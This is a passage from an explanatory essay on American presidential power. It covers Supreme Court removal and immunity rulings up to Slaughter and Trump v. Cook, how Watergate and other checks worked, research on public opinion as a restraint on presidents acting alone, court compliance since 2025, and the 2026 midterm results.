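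In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously for the executor, holding that Congress could protect the commissioners from dismissal. They described the commission's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", meaning that it filled in the details of broad laws and judged individual cases. They distinguished this from purely executive work, such as running a post office. Within weeks the House added similar protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board, and Congress went on to create dozens of independent agencies.

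In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court went further. It voted seven to one, with Scalia dissenting, to uphold a law that let the attorney general dismiss an independent counsel only for good cause. Independent counsels investigated and prosecuted crimes by senior officials, which is hard to describe as anything but executive work. The majority no longer relied on the "quasi" labels and instead asked whether the restriction kept the president from performing his constitutional duties.

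The Court began to reverse direction in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). Members of that board had two layers of protection from removal. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission could remove them, and only for cause, and the president could remove the commissioners only for cause. The Court voted five to four to strike down the board members' protection but left the board in place.

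In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court held, again by five to four, that the president must be able to fire the bureau's single director at will. It now treated removal at will as the general rule, with exceptions for expert commissions and some lower-ranking officers. In a part of the opinion that two colleagues joined, Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by giving the bureau several members. If Congress had done so, *Slaughter* would probably have struck down those members' protection from removal at will six years later.

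### How the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*

Trump fired both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and didn't accuse either of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Rebecca Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the same commission and the same removal clause.

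The Supreme Court had already hinted that it disagreed. In May 2025, in a case about members of two other boards, the Court wrote that the president "likely" had the power to fire the heads of independent agencies, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed officials* (2025). Kagan objected that her colleagues were using an emergency ruling to revise existing law.

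In *Slaughter*, Roberts reasoned that the commissioners were the president's subordinates because all of the commission's work was executing the law. The commission writes binding rules under some eighty statutes, investigates companies, judges some cases itself and brings others in federal court, where it has won penalties in the billions of dollars. Roberts called the 1935 Court's view of the agency as a mere assistant to Congress and the courts "almost fictional". He answered the argument that Congress had relied on that ruling for ninety years by saying that no branch can acquire another's power through "adverse possession", the rule that can eventually make a squatter the owner of land.

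Roberts left several questions open, including whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court. He also did not discuss civil servants. An 1886 decision, *United States v. Perkins*, still allows Congress to protect lower-ranking officers whom department heads appoint. But Roberts quoted Madison's description of a "chain of dependence" that reaches down to "the lowest officers", and Sotomayor doubts that his reasoning can be limited to top officials. In *Slaughter and the expansion of presidential power* (2026), the public administration scholar Donald Kettl warned that the ruling may be only the start of a broader reshaping of the executive branch.

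Roberts presented the decision as recognising "what has been clear for a century". Trump hailed it as "greatly increasing Presidential Power", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*.

The size of the increase is uncertain, because presidents already had influence over these agencies. They often choose the chair and shape the budget, and Sotomayor herself points out that the trade commission's priorities changed with each administration. The larger effect may be to weaken the rule that no more than three of the five commissioners can belong to one party. A president can now satisfy it by firing commissioners from the other party and leaving their seats empty. When the Court ruled, the commission had two members, neither a Democrat. Even so, being able to fire officials is not the same as controlling their daily work,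 although Rozenshtein expects AI to narrow that gap.

### Why Lisa Cook kept her job

Roberts also wrote the majority opinion in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which the Supreme Court decided five to four on the same day. Lisa Cook is a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 a housing official accused her of mortgage fraud. Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" and a few days later sent her a dismissal letter. No president had tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

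The Court let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues, on the ground that Trump had not followed the proper procedure. In 1901 and 1903 the Court had said that an officer with a protected fixed term must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Congress created the Federal Reserve a decade later, and Roberts presumed that it had legislated with that rule in mind. Cook was entitled at least to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, though an exchange of letters would have been enough.

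Trump can therefore try again to remove Cook. If he does, a court can consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to her duties. Roberts wrote that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, but he didn't fully define the term, and the Court did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud.

Roberts went beyond procedure only to answer Justice Clarence Thomas, who argued in dissent that the Constitution lets presidents fire Federal Reserve governors at will. Roberts replied that the early Congresses had kept the First and Second Banks of the United States outside presidential control, and that the Federal Reserve follows in that tradition. The government had not disputed the point, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected to discussing it so early in the case.

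This exception is awkward for the accountability argument. Interest rates matter to voters at least as much as advertising rules, yet voters can't hold a president responsible for governors the president can't dismiss. Thomas applies the theory more consistently. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who was in the majority in both cases, openly acknowledged the practical stakes, writing that he would not "risk destabilizing the U.S. economy" by leaving the question open.

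### Immunity from prosecution

While removal law determines which officials a president can fire for disobedience, *Trump v. United States* (July 2024) concerns whether a former president can be prosecuted. A grand jury had charged Trump with conspiring to overturn the 2020 election. The Court held, by six votes to three, that former presidents have absolute immunity from criminal prosecution for exercising their core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and no immunity for unofficial ones. To overcome the presumption, prosecutors must show that the case poses no danger of intruding on the executive branch's authority and functions. Judges may not consider the president's motives when deciding which acts were official.

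Roberts, who also wrote the opinion in Trump v. United States, counted the removal of senior officers among the president's core powers. According to the indictment, Trump had pressed the Justice Department to tell states that it had significant concerns about their elections, and had threatened to replace the acting attorney general for refusing. The Court ruled that prosecutors could not charge Trump for these actions.

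A president can therefore fire an official for refusing an illegal order and face no criminal charge for the firing. The order remains illegal, and a court can still block it. A subordinate who carries it out is not immune, but the president can pardon them for federal crimes. Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the president was now "a king above the law". Roberts accused the dissenters of fearmongering with extreme hypotheticals and worried more that presidents would hesitate to act because a successor might prosecute them.

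### How critics link the theory to the growth of power

In *Phantoms of a Beleaguered Republic* (2021), the political scientists Stephen Skowronek, John Dearborn and Desmond King argue that two phantoms, the unitary executive and the "deep state", reinforce each other. The deep state is a supposed network of officials who secretly undermine elected presidents. If a president claims control of the whole executive branch, ordinary resistance from a government lawyer or scientist looks like sabotage, which seems to justify tighter control. For instance, after Trump fired the FBI director James Comey in 2017, the Justice Department appointed a special counsel to take over the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Trump saw the investigation as a plot against him.

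Skowronek, Dearborn and King see these officials as more than obstacles. They find a useful "depth" in American government, meaning the knowledge, professional standards and legal duties that tie officials to Congress and the courts as well as to the president.

Skowronek traced the theory's origins in a 2009 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. Early twentieth-century progressives built up the presidency to provide national leadership for a modern economy, and they expected expert administrators, organised interests and public opinion to keep it in check. Conservatives of the Reagan era inherited the enlarged office and gave it a constitutional justification that left out those restraints. Parties also restrained presidents less by then, because candidates won nominations in primaries and owed less to party leaders.

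The political scientists William Howell and Terry Moe put more weight on what the two parties want from government. In *Trajectory of Power* (2025), they argue that the growth of the administrative state strengthened presidents of both parties for most of the twentieth century, but that the parties diverged under Reagan. Democrats generally needed working agencies to carry out their programmes, while Republicans wanted to cut back agencies whose programmes were often too popular for Congress to repeal. A president acting alone could do much of that by dismissing staff or declining to enforce rules, which gave conservatives a strong reason to develop a theory of complete presidential control. Howell and Moe see Trump as the product of a long development, much as Schlesinger saw Nixon.

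Like Schlesinger, William Howell and Terry Moe had once been friendlier to presidential power. *Relic* (2016) proposed that presidents write bills that Congress would have to vote on without amending them.

Their account explains who built the theory better than it explains who benefits from it. Kagan's 2001 article described, largely with approval, how Bill Clinton had directed the agencies. In 2021 Joe Biden fired the head of the Social Security Administration, who had statutory protection, after his Justice Department concluded that recent Supreme Court decisions allowed it. The theory also cannot explain most of the growth in the executive branch's scope, which happened while *Humphrey's Executor* was still good law.

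Justice Gorsuch, who supports the theory, joined the majority in *Slaughter* but wrote a solo concurrence about the power the president had just acquired. He argued that before 1935, Congress knew any power it gave an agency might end up in the president's hands. *Humphrey's Executor*, decided that year, made delegation seem safer, so Congress gave independent agencies power to write rules and judge disputes, and let some of them in effect create crimes. The agencies kept those powers after *Slaughter*, but the president now controls the people who use them.

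Gorsuch is most concerned about what a president could do with all the agencies together. A company that has offended the White House might survive one investigation by the communications regulator, but it would have more trouble if the trade commission also outlawed one of its business practices and the securities regulator brought a case. He notes that in September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission hinted at action against broadcasters over a television host's remarks. But that was nine months before *Slaughter*, so that sort of pressure didn't require the decision.

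Gorsuch also accepts that Congress might have delegated just as much without *Humphrey's Executor*, since Congress gave broad powers to agencies that presidents already controlled. If so, the 1935 decision did less to enlarge the government than he suspects, but the president would still have gained control of more of the government in 2026.

### Whether removal law works like a ratchet

Removal law, taken alone, has both strengthened and weakened presidential control. In 1867 Congress overrode Andrew Johnson's veto to pass the Tenure of Office Act, which required the Senate's consent to dismiss most officers. Congress repealed the act in 1887, the same year it created the Interstate Commerce Commission and protected the commissioners from dismissal without cause. *Myers* strengthened the president's removal power in 1926. Nine years later, with four members of the *Myers* majority still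 serving, the Court gave that ruling a narrow scope.

Limits on the president's power to remove officials grew during the Depression, the Second World War and the Cold War, when Schlesinger's and Higgs's accounts suggest presidents should have gained control. Congress created more agencies whose leaders were protected from removal during the New Deal, and the Court was still approving new limits in 1988. The later shift toward the president also had no obvious crisis behind it. A better explanation is that presidents appointed justices who accepted arguments Reagan's lawyers had made.

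The pattern looks more like a ratchet when scope and control are considered together. When Taft wrote *Myers*, the president had broad authority to fire people in a fairly small government. Congress then built a much larger one, partly on the understanding that presidents would not fully control it. *Slaughter* removed that limit on presidential control but left the government's powers in place. Sotomayor called this a "bait and switch" on Congress.

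The veto makes the change hard to reverse, as Katyal had warned twenty years earlier. Gorsuch calls this a "ratchet effect". The Court's decisions since 2010 also resemble a gradual buildup. The first two struck down unusual arrangements and left *Humphrey's Executor* standing, and Roberts then cited both as evidence that little of that precedent remained.

### Which steps could be undone, and by whom

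A later president acting alone could reverse some of the changes. In 2025 Trump ordered many independent agencies to submit important rules to the White House for review, and a successor could withdraw the order. A successor could also begin repealing a 2026 regulation that makes it easier to dismiss tens of thousands more civil servants. But such reversals may not last. Biden revoked an earlier version of that policy in January 2021, and Trump restored it on his first day back in office.

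Congress can't restore the trade commissioners' protection from removal by statute, because the Court held that the Constitution forbids it. Congress could still narrow the commission's powers or make them expire after a set number of years, subject to the president's veto. It could also create independent bodies that only investigate and advise. Congress has more leverage through funding, since most agencies need new appropriations every year and either chamber can refuse to pass them. But cutting a regulator's funding to restrain the president also deprives the public of whatever the regulator was doing well.

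The courts have more options. Gorsuch wants them to stop Congress from delegating its lawmaking power and to move more disputes from agencies to judges and juries. That would reduce the scope of the executive branch while leaving the president in full control of what remained. He has had limited success so far. In 2025, the Court rejected a challenge to Congress's delegation of power over a telephone subsidy fund, with Gorsuch dissenting.

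Another possible challenge is that an agency cannot survive without the independence Congress intended it to have. Judges usually strike out the invalid clause and keep the rest of the law, but Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* notes that the Court did not decide in *Slaughter* whether the agency could survive. If a court found that Congress would have preferred no commission to one under presidential control, the president could lose the agency's powers altogether.

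The Federal Reserve's protection is different because it rests on a statute that the Court has upheld. Congress could repeal that statute, and a president who wanted lower interest rates would gladly sign the repeal.

A future Court could overrule *Slaughter* or the immunity decision, but Congress can't reverse either by ordinary law. A constitutional amendment could also reverse them, but it normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses and approval by 38 states. Congress has not proposed a successful one since 1971.

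## The case that American checks have held

People who believe that American checks work tend to start with Richard Nixon. He won 49 of the 50 states in November 1972, and twenty-one months later he resigned because he was about to lose an impeachment trial. He commanded the FBI, the CIA and the Justice Department and tried to use all three to protect himself, but he was still forced out, without any change to the Constitution.

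Some presidents have lied, spied on their rivals or locked people up without trial. But none has cancelled a national election or stayed in office after losing one, and several who openly took more power had to give it back.

### How Nixon fell

On June 17, 1972, police arrested five burglars in the Democratic Party's offices at the Watergate complex in Washington. One of them, James McCord, ran security for Nixon's re-election committee. Six days later Nixon approved a plan for the CIA to warn the FBI off part of the case, on the pretext that agents might expose a secret operation. His own recording system taped the conversation.

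Officials were the first to resist Nixon. Vernon Walters, the deputy director of the CIA, delivered the White House's warning to the FBI to limit its Watergate investigation, but within two weeks he refused to put it in writing, so the FBI continued investigating. That September, the White House gave the head of the IRS a list of several hundred opponents to investigate. The IRS chief showed it to George Shultz, the treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and then locked it in a safe. Meanwhile, Mark Felt, the second most senior official at the FBI, was secretly helping Bob Woodward, a reporter at *The Washington Post*.

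Woodward and his colleague Carl Bernstein traced money from the re-election committee to the burglars, and in October they reported that the break-in was part of a larger campaign of spying and sabotage. Most voters were unconcerned. The journalist Edward Jay Epstein argued in 1974 that reporters had received too much credit, because FBI agents and prosecutors had found most of the facts first. His criticism is fair, but those investigators all worked for Nixon's administration, and their superiors would have found it harder to close the case quietly once the *Post* had printed what the investigators knew.

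John Sirica, the judge at the burglars' trial in January 1973, didn't believe that the conspiracy stopped with the defendants. In March, days before sentencing, McCord wrote to him that witnesses had lied under oath and that the defendants had come under pressure to keep quiet. Sirica then took a heavy-handed approach to getting at the truth, giving five of the others provisional terms of up to forty years and telling them he would take their cooperation into account.

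The Senate had voted 77 to 0 to investigate, and Ervin's committee held televised hearings that summer. John Dean, whom Nixon had just fired as White House counsel, accused the president of joining the cover-up. In July another former aide, Alexander Butterfield, revealed that the tapes existed. Senators also used their power over appointments, refusing to confirm Elliot Richardson as attorney general until he promised them an independent special prosecutor. Richardson picked Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor.

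Cox subpoenaed nine of the tapes, and two courts backed him. On Saturday, October 20, 1973, Nixon ordered Richardson to fire Cox. Richardson refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and Robert Bork, the third-ranking official in the Justice Department, fired Cox. People sent hundreds of thousands of telegrams to Washington, most of them angry. Within three days Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes, and he soon had to accept a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski.

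Jaworski demanded 64 more conversations. In July 1974 the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 0 that Nixon had to produce them, and three of the eight justices were his own appointees. Days later, six of the seventeen Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee joined the Democrats in voting to recommend impeaching him for obstructing justice. The tape of the CIA conversation became public on August 5, and Republican leaders told Nixon he had about fifteen votes left in the Senate, where he needed 34 to avoid removal. He resigned on August 9.

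The courts had no practical way to seize the tapes. Nixon gave them up largely because Congress would almost certainly have impeached him for refusing. Congress lacked proof until the courts obtained it, and both relied on officials and reporters to keep the case open. If four things must all go right, and each has an independent 80 percent chance, all four will go right only 41 percent of the time. If any one of the four would be enough, the chance of success is 94 percent even when each has only a 50 percent chance.

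Checks held in Watergate partly because one prosecutor could replace another and partly through luck. Nixon had Archibald Cox fired, but the next special prosecutor was just as determined. Nothing could have replaced the tapes, though. Without them, the case would have been largely John Dean's word against the president's, and Nixon could have burned them before Cox subpoenaed them. Democrats also controlled both houses of Congress throughout.

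### Other presidents who had to back down

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and he gave them back eight weeks later when the Supreme Court ruled against him. In 1971, activists stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed them to newspapers, and a Senate committee under Frank Church later exposed the bureau's long campaign to disrupt civil rights and antiwar groups. Between 2004 and 2008, George W. Bush lost four Supreme Court cases over the detention of terrorism suspects. The last restored the Guantánamo prisoners' right to challenge their detention in court. When Trump tried to overturn his defeat in 2020, judges he had appointed rejected his side's lawsuits, and his vice president, Mike Pence, refused to throw out electoral votes.

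These reversals took very different amounts of time. The steel companies waited eight weeks to get their mills back, the FBI's programme ran for fifteen years before it ended, and Guantánamo's first prisoners were held for more than six years before the Court restored their right to challenge their detention. Truman's seizure was probably reversed faster largely because he had acted in public, against rich companies with good lawyers.

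### The people watching George W. Bush

Jack Goldsmith, a conservative law professor, spent less than a year in 2003 and 2004 running the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the executive branch what the law allows. He withdrew memos that had justified brutal interrogations and concluded that part of a secret surveillance programme was unlawful. In March 2004 the leaders of the department and the director of the FBI prepared to resign over that programme, and Bush agreed to change it.

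In *Power and Constraint* (2012), Goldsmith argues that presidents after September 11 had more people watching them than earlier presidents did. Reporters revealed secret prisons and warrantless wiretapping. The CIA's own inspector general wrote a damning report on the agency's interrogations. Civil liberties groups sued for documents, and military lawyers assigned to defend Guantánamo prisoners fought the government that employed them. Goldsmith thinks this scrutiny helps explain why Barack Obama, who had campaigned against many of Bush's policies, kept so many of them. By 2009 it had forced changes, and Congress and the courts had approved much of what remained.

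A follower of Schlesinger could cite the same history as evidence that presidential power ratchets upward, since powers that Bush improvised became settled practice for both parties. Goldsmith accepts that scrutiny strengthened the presidency by making its powers more legitimate. The watchers he describes did more to change how presidents used those powers than to take them away.

Some of the officials who monitor the executive branch also depend on the president's tolerance. Trump fired about seventeen inspectors general on one night in January 2025. A judge later ruled that the firings were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors.

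### Holding back in advance

Goldsmith's watchers mostly react to things a president has done, while Christenson and Kriner are more interested in what presidents never try. They think formal checks are weak, since even a president who loses in court can often rewrite the order, as Trump did with his 2017 ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries. As Christenson explained to the Niskanen Center, this makes it puzzling that presidents take so few major unilateral actions, only about one a month by the pair's count.

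They answer that a president who acts alone risks a political fight, more difficulty passing other measures, and a loss of public support. Presidents expect these consequences, so they may hold back even if no judge or member of Congress has done anything yet.

Obama's immigration policy in 2014 is a rare visible example of electoral pressure restraining a president. He had promised to act without Congress by the end of the summer. Democratic senators facing difficult elections were alarmed, and he waited until after the November vote to announce that he would protect millions of people from deportation. The fear of losing votes delayed the policy by a few months, and the courts eventually stopped it.

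Christenson and Kriner tested parts of the theory with survey experiments. In five experiments on criticism from Congress, they randomly assigned some respondents to read only about a president's action and others to also read about an objection to it. Because assignment was random, any sizeable gap in support between the groups is probably due to the objection. *The Specter of Supreme Court Criticism* (Christenson and Kriner 2017) added two more experiments in national surveys and found that even speculation about a court challenge could reduce support.

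That effect may be fragile. On some issues, it seemed to depend on how much respondents supported the Supreme Court in general. *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush* (Walker, 2026) reported that the Court's approval ratings were at record lows in 2026. A warning from the justices may therefore sway fewer people now.

To find out whether presidents respond to public opinion, Christenson and Kriner (2019), in *Does Public Opinion Constrain Presidential Unilateralism?*, looked at approval ratings and major executive orders over time. They used vector autoregression, a method that predicts each series from its own past and the past of the other. In simplified form, the equation for orders is

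orders now = a + b × past orders + c × past approval + error.

If c is zero, the president's past popularity doesn't help predict how many orders will follow. Checking whether c is zero is a test of Granger causality. A second equation tests whether past orders help predict approval. Christenson and Kriner found that rising approval led to more major orders and low approval to fewer. Many scholars had expected weak presidents to issue more orders because they couldn't get bills through Congress.

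The result is consistent with presidents fearing the public, but Granger causality shows only that one series helps predict another, and something else could drive both. New presidents, for example, tend to be popular and also have many orders ready to sign. The political scientist Jon Rogowski told the Niskanen Center that better evidence would require a list of everything presidents wanted to do alone, so that researchers could see which plans they dropped because the public objected.

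Rogowski also has evidence that presidents act alone far more often. He and Aaron Kaufman collected about 34,000 directives from 1946 to 2020, or about 450 a year, including memoranda and other documents that attract less attention than executive orders. They estimate that a fifth were significant, which is about 90 a year and more than seven times the rate Christenson and Kriner found. Much of the gap comes from definitions, since Christenson and Kriner count an action as major only if *The New York Times* treated it as one.

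Kaufman and Rogowski find that when the other party controls Congress, presidents rely more on memoranda and other less visible directives, and may issue more directives overall. This is a problem for the theory because, if fear of criticism leads a president to choose less visible directives, fewer major orders will make the news even though the president is still making policy alone.

### Whether voters mind presidents acting alone

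Christenson and Kriner think few Americans instinctively object to a president acting alone. Most judge the action by whether they like the policy and the president, and someone has to persuade them that acting alone is a problem. If they are right, public opinion checks a president only as much as the president's critics can sway it. When the president's party controls Congress and Congress stays quiet, much of the public will stay quiet too.

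Rogowski and Andrew Reeves disagree. In *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018), they ran three national survey experiments comparing reactions to a president who achieves a policy through Congress with reactions to one who achieves the same policy alone. Respondents judged the president more negatively for acting alone, especially if they supported the policy. This is surprising because supporters had the most to gain, but it may be partly because opponents already disliked the president's actions and had little approval left to withdraw. Reeves and Rogowski also found that people's general attitudes toward unilateral power helped explain how they judged particular actions by presidents from Lincoln to Obama.

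The two sides agree that a president can lose support by acting alone, but they disagree about whether this happens automatically. Reeves and Rogowski argue that voters resist somewhat even when Congress is silent, which would make the check much sturdier. But in their experiments, they told respondents directly how a president had acted. Outside a survey, many voters may hear only what the president did, such as cutting their student debt or closing the border.

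### Weak laws and strong politics

In *The Executive Unbound*, Posner and Vermeule, the law professors who trust politics to restrain presidents, explain more fully why legal limits fail. They argue that Congress works too slowly to manage a crisis, so it writes vague laws that leave the important choices to the president. Judges usually get involved later, know less than the officials in front of them, and fear being blamed if they block something necessary. One of their main examples is the 2008 financial crisis, when the House voted down a $700 billion bank rescue, then passed a revised version four days later that gave the treasury secretary enormous discretion.

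Posner and Vermeule argue that presidents restrain themselves because they need people to trust them. Voters can't easily tell a real emergency from an invented one, so a president who wants their support has reason to give up some freedom of action. One way to do this is to appoint members of the other party, who would probably complain if something were wrong. Posner and Vermeule conclude that Americans worry too much about tyranny.

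However, law and politics are hard to separate. Christenson and Kriner's experiments suggest that a lawsuit can damage a president politically before any judge has ruled. Nixon obeyed the Supreme Court in 1974 partly because of what Congress would have done if he had refused, and the Court's ruling had created that political danger. Politics also depends on law. Voters can punish a president only if the election takes place on time, officials count the votes honestly and reporters can publish what they find.

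### The courts since January 2025

Trump's second term has severely tested these ideas. By May 2026, opponents had filed more than 700 lawsuits against his administration's policies, and judges had at least temporarily blocked its actions in roughly 250 of them. The Supreme Court then decided which of those blocks would last.

The administration won two cases and lost three in final rulings on Trump's policies during the term that ended in June 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expanded Trump's power but was unwilling to go as far*. The losses were on important policies. Roll Call's *SCOTUS term marked by shifts to the right, some checks on Trump* (2026) lists four major initiatives that the justices stopped that term. They struck down much of his tariff programme, kept the National Guard out of Chicago, let Lisa Cook stay at the Federal Reserve, and rejected Trump's order denying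 citizenship to some children born in the United States. Chief Justice Roberts, a conservative, wrote three of the four opinions.

The Court's emergency docket produced a very different record. The government can use it to ask the justices to let a policy go ahead while a lawsuit continues, and they often decide without a full hearing or a written explanation. As of July, the administration had won 21 such cases and lost six, according to the ABA Journal. The justices let it dismiss 16,000 federal workers, gut the Education Department and freeze $4 billion in foreign aid. These rulings are provisional, but a dismantled agency will be hard to rebuild even if the government later loses.

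The government's 78 percent win rate, 21 cases out of 27, doesn't measure how much of what Trump did was lawful, because the government picks which defeats to take to the Supreme Court and presumably picks those it expects the Court to reverse. Walker found that the administration had filed 41 emergency applications by late September 2026, compared with 19 in Joe Biden's four years and eight in the sixteen years of George W. Bush and Obama. The White House attributes the increase to "activist" judges issuing so many injunctions, while critics attribute it to the number of legally doubtful policies.

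For courts to check a president, his opponents also have to be willing to sue. In 2025 Trump issued orders punishing law firms that had represented or employed his adversaries. Four firms challenged the orders, and trial judges found all four orders unconstitutional, according to Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025). Nine other large firms made deals with the White House instead of suing, promising about $940 million in free legal work.

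### Whether officials obeyed

Thanawala (2026), in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, found 31 policy lawsuits in the administration's first fifteen months in which district judges had ruled that it was violating an order. These were about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had blocked the administration. Former judges and legal scholars could recall at most a few violations over the full four-year terms of other recent presidents.

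Defenders of the resilient checks narrative can point out that no judge made such a finding in the other seven in eight. Officials also eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 cases. In another 15, higher courts either allowed the underlying policy or limited what the district judge could do about the violation. A lawyer at a conservative legal group told Thanawala that the administration was "generally complying, appealing and winning". But a judge's order binds the government until a higher court lifts it, so winning later doesn't excuse ignoring the order in the meantime.

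Much of the resistance to court orders has been evasive rather than open. In one case, a judge barred the Department of Homeland Security from requiring states to help with immigration enforcement to receive disaster money. The department kept the condition in some grants but added that it would apply only if a higher court overruled him. The judge, a George W. Bush appointee, called this "ham-handed". Officials who do this still feel obliged to claim that they are obeying, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't much help states that are waiting for the money.

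Compliance has been much worse in immigration detention, where detainees file habeas corpus petitions asking a judge to decide whether the government may hold them. In April 2026 Lawfare, a legal affairs site, published 300 cases in which the government had violated a court order. The violations ranged from late paperwork to deporting people whom a judge had ordered it to keep in the country. By early December the count was 1,444 (Pompilio 2026, *1,444 Cases*). Many thousands of detainees have gone to court, so the count doesn't show how often the government violates orders. Some of the growth also comes from finding older cases. Still, nobody can follow every detainee's case as closely as a small team of reporters can follow a few dozen policy lawsuits.

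Judges have responded by trusting the government less. Courts normally presume that officials act in good faith and tell the truth, which lawyers call the presumption of regularity. By November 2025, Just Security had found more than 60 cases in which judges expressed distrust of information from the government, up from about 35 two months earlier. If judges stop taking officials at their word, they will demand more evidence and write tighter orders, which makes evasion harder but also slows each case.

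### What *Trump v. CASA* changed

Until June 2025, a single district judge could issue a universal, or nationwide, injunction, which forbids the government to apply a policy to anyone. Presidents of both parties had complained about this because opponents could file in several courts and needed only one sympathetic judge. That month, six U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* that universal injunctions "likely exceed the equitable authority that Congress has given to federal courts". Judges could still protect the people who had sued, but generally no one else.

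Suppose a policy unlawfully cuts off payments to a million people and a thousand of them sue. Before *CASA*, one early victory could restore payments to all one million. After *CASA*, the government might lose and still withhold payments from the other 999,000 until they sued or a higher court settled the question.

The justices left several ways around this. Sohoni (2026, *Stanford Law Review*) lists class actions, lawsuits by states or associations, and the federal law that lets courts set aside unlawful regulations. An injunction can also cover people other than the plaintiffs if the plaintiffs can't get complete relief otherwise. Two weeks after *CASA*, a judge in New Hampshire used a class action to protect all the children whom Trump's citizenship order would have affected (Reason, *Nationwide Injunctions, a Crucial Check on Presidential Power, Are Not Dead Yet*, 2026). The order never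 took effect, and the Supreme Court struck it down a year later.

Nationwide injunctions have become less common since *Trump v. CASA*. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* counts 34 cases in roughly the first five months of Trump's term, before the ruling. There were 16 in the year after it, according to Legis1's summary of the report, so the pace fell from about seven a month to little more than one. It fell partly because lawyers switched to other kinds of lawsuit, and probably also because the administration announced many of its boldest policies in its first weeks. *CASA* seems to have made stopping a policy nationwide slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

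Congress could also pass a law restoring universal injunctions. The justices based their decision on a 1789 statute and took no position on whether the Constitution forbids such injunctions, as LLRX's *What the Supreme Court ruling against 'universal injunctions' means for court challenges* points out. But any president who benefits from the ruling can veto the bill.

### The 2026 midterms and the next Congress

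In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. They took at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their most since 1992, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported that they also gained seven seats in the Senate, which Republicans had controlled 53 to 47. At least three of the Democrats' House gains came in Florida districts that Republican legislators had redrawn to prevent them from winning.

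The midterm result is good evidence that American elections can still take power away from a president's party. It is weaker evidence that voters punish presidents for exceeding their authority. NPR found that the campaign was mainly about the cost of living and perceived corruption, and the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm anyway. Elections can check a president even when voters know little about constitutional limits, but only if those voters are unhappy. A president who seized new powers during an economic boom might have done much better.

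When the new Congress meets in January 2027, its most useful power will be investigation, which doesn't need the president's signature. Committees can demand documents and testimony on any problem that Congress might address through legislation, a principle the Supreme Court has upheld since 1927, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Political Wire's *Will Congress Finally Rein in the Presidency?* (2026). Democrats plan to investigate the independence of the Justice Department and the Trump family's businesses, among other things. Kriner and Eric Schickler found in 2014 that congressional investigations had tended to lower presidents' approval ratings, so hearings may hurt the president's standing with the public even if they produce no new law.

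Witnesses can stall, though. If someone defies a subpoena, the House can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department answers to the president. The House can also sue, which takes time. It subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office.

The Senate can now refuse to confirm Trump's judges, who serve for life, so this limit will outlast him. It can also reject his cabinet nominees, although presidents have often filled vacant posts with acting officials for months at a time. Democrats can bargain over the twelve annual spending bills that keep the government running. But a shutdown would hurt their own voters too, and Republican senators can still block most bills with a filibuster, which takes sixty votes to end.

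Democrats can't override a veto without Republican votes. Their 258 House members are 32 short of two thirds if everyone votes, and the gap in the Senate is proportionally wider. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto". Convicting him in an impeachment trial would take 67 senators, including a substantial number of Republicans. Congress can therefore stop Trump from getting new laws, money and judges much more easily than it can take back powers he already uses.

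### A president who answers only to a base

Christenson and Kriner argue that fears of an imperial presidency are overblown as long as presidents care about public opinion. According to Christenson, most of this restraint from public opinion comes from independents and voters in the other party, because a president's own supporters generally go along with whatever the president does. A president who listened only to those supporters would face very little restraint.

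In his first two years, Trump issued more significant orders than any president since Jimmy Carter. But Christenson told the Niskanen Center in 2023 that Trump's orders followed his approval among independents and Democrats about as closely as earlier presidents' orders had followed their approval among independents and the opposing party, and that Trump was no more responsive to his base than they had been. In June 2018, after a public outcry, Trump also dropped his policy of separating migrant families. Christenson would not guess what a second Trump term might bring.

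Trump signed about 225 executive orders in 2025, more than in his whole first term. Roughly 140 of them came in the first hundred days, and the pace then fell by about three quarters as his approval declined. Christenson and Kriner's theory would predict this slowdown, but it also happens when a president arrives with a long list of planned orders and works through it. A proper test would count only major actions and compare Trump with other presidents at the same stage.

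Trump has less to lose than they assumed, because he can't run again and needs Congress for few of his policies. Republicans in Congress do face voters, but many of them fear a primary more than a general election. In Texas, Trump backed state attorney general Ken Paxton against the sitting Republican senator, John Cornyn, and Paxton won the nomination. Paxton lost in November to James Talarico, the first Democrat to win a Senate election there since 1988, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026). Independents and Democrats did punish Trump's party in that race, but not until almost two years into his term.

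## Whether the limits imposed after Watergate lasted

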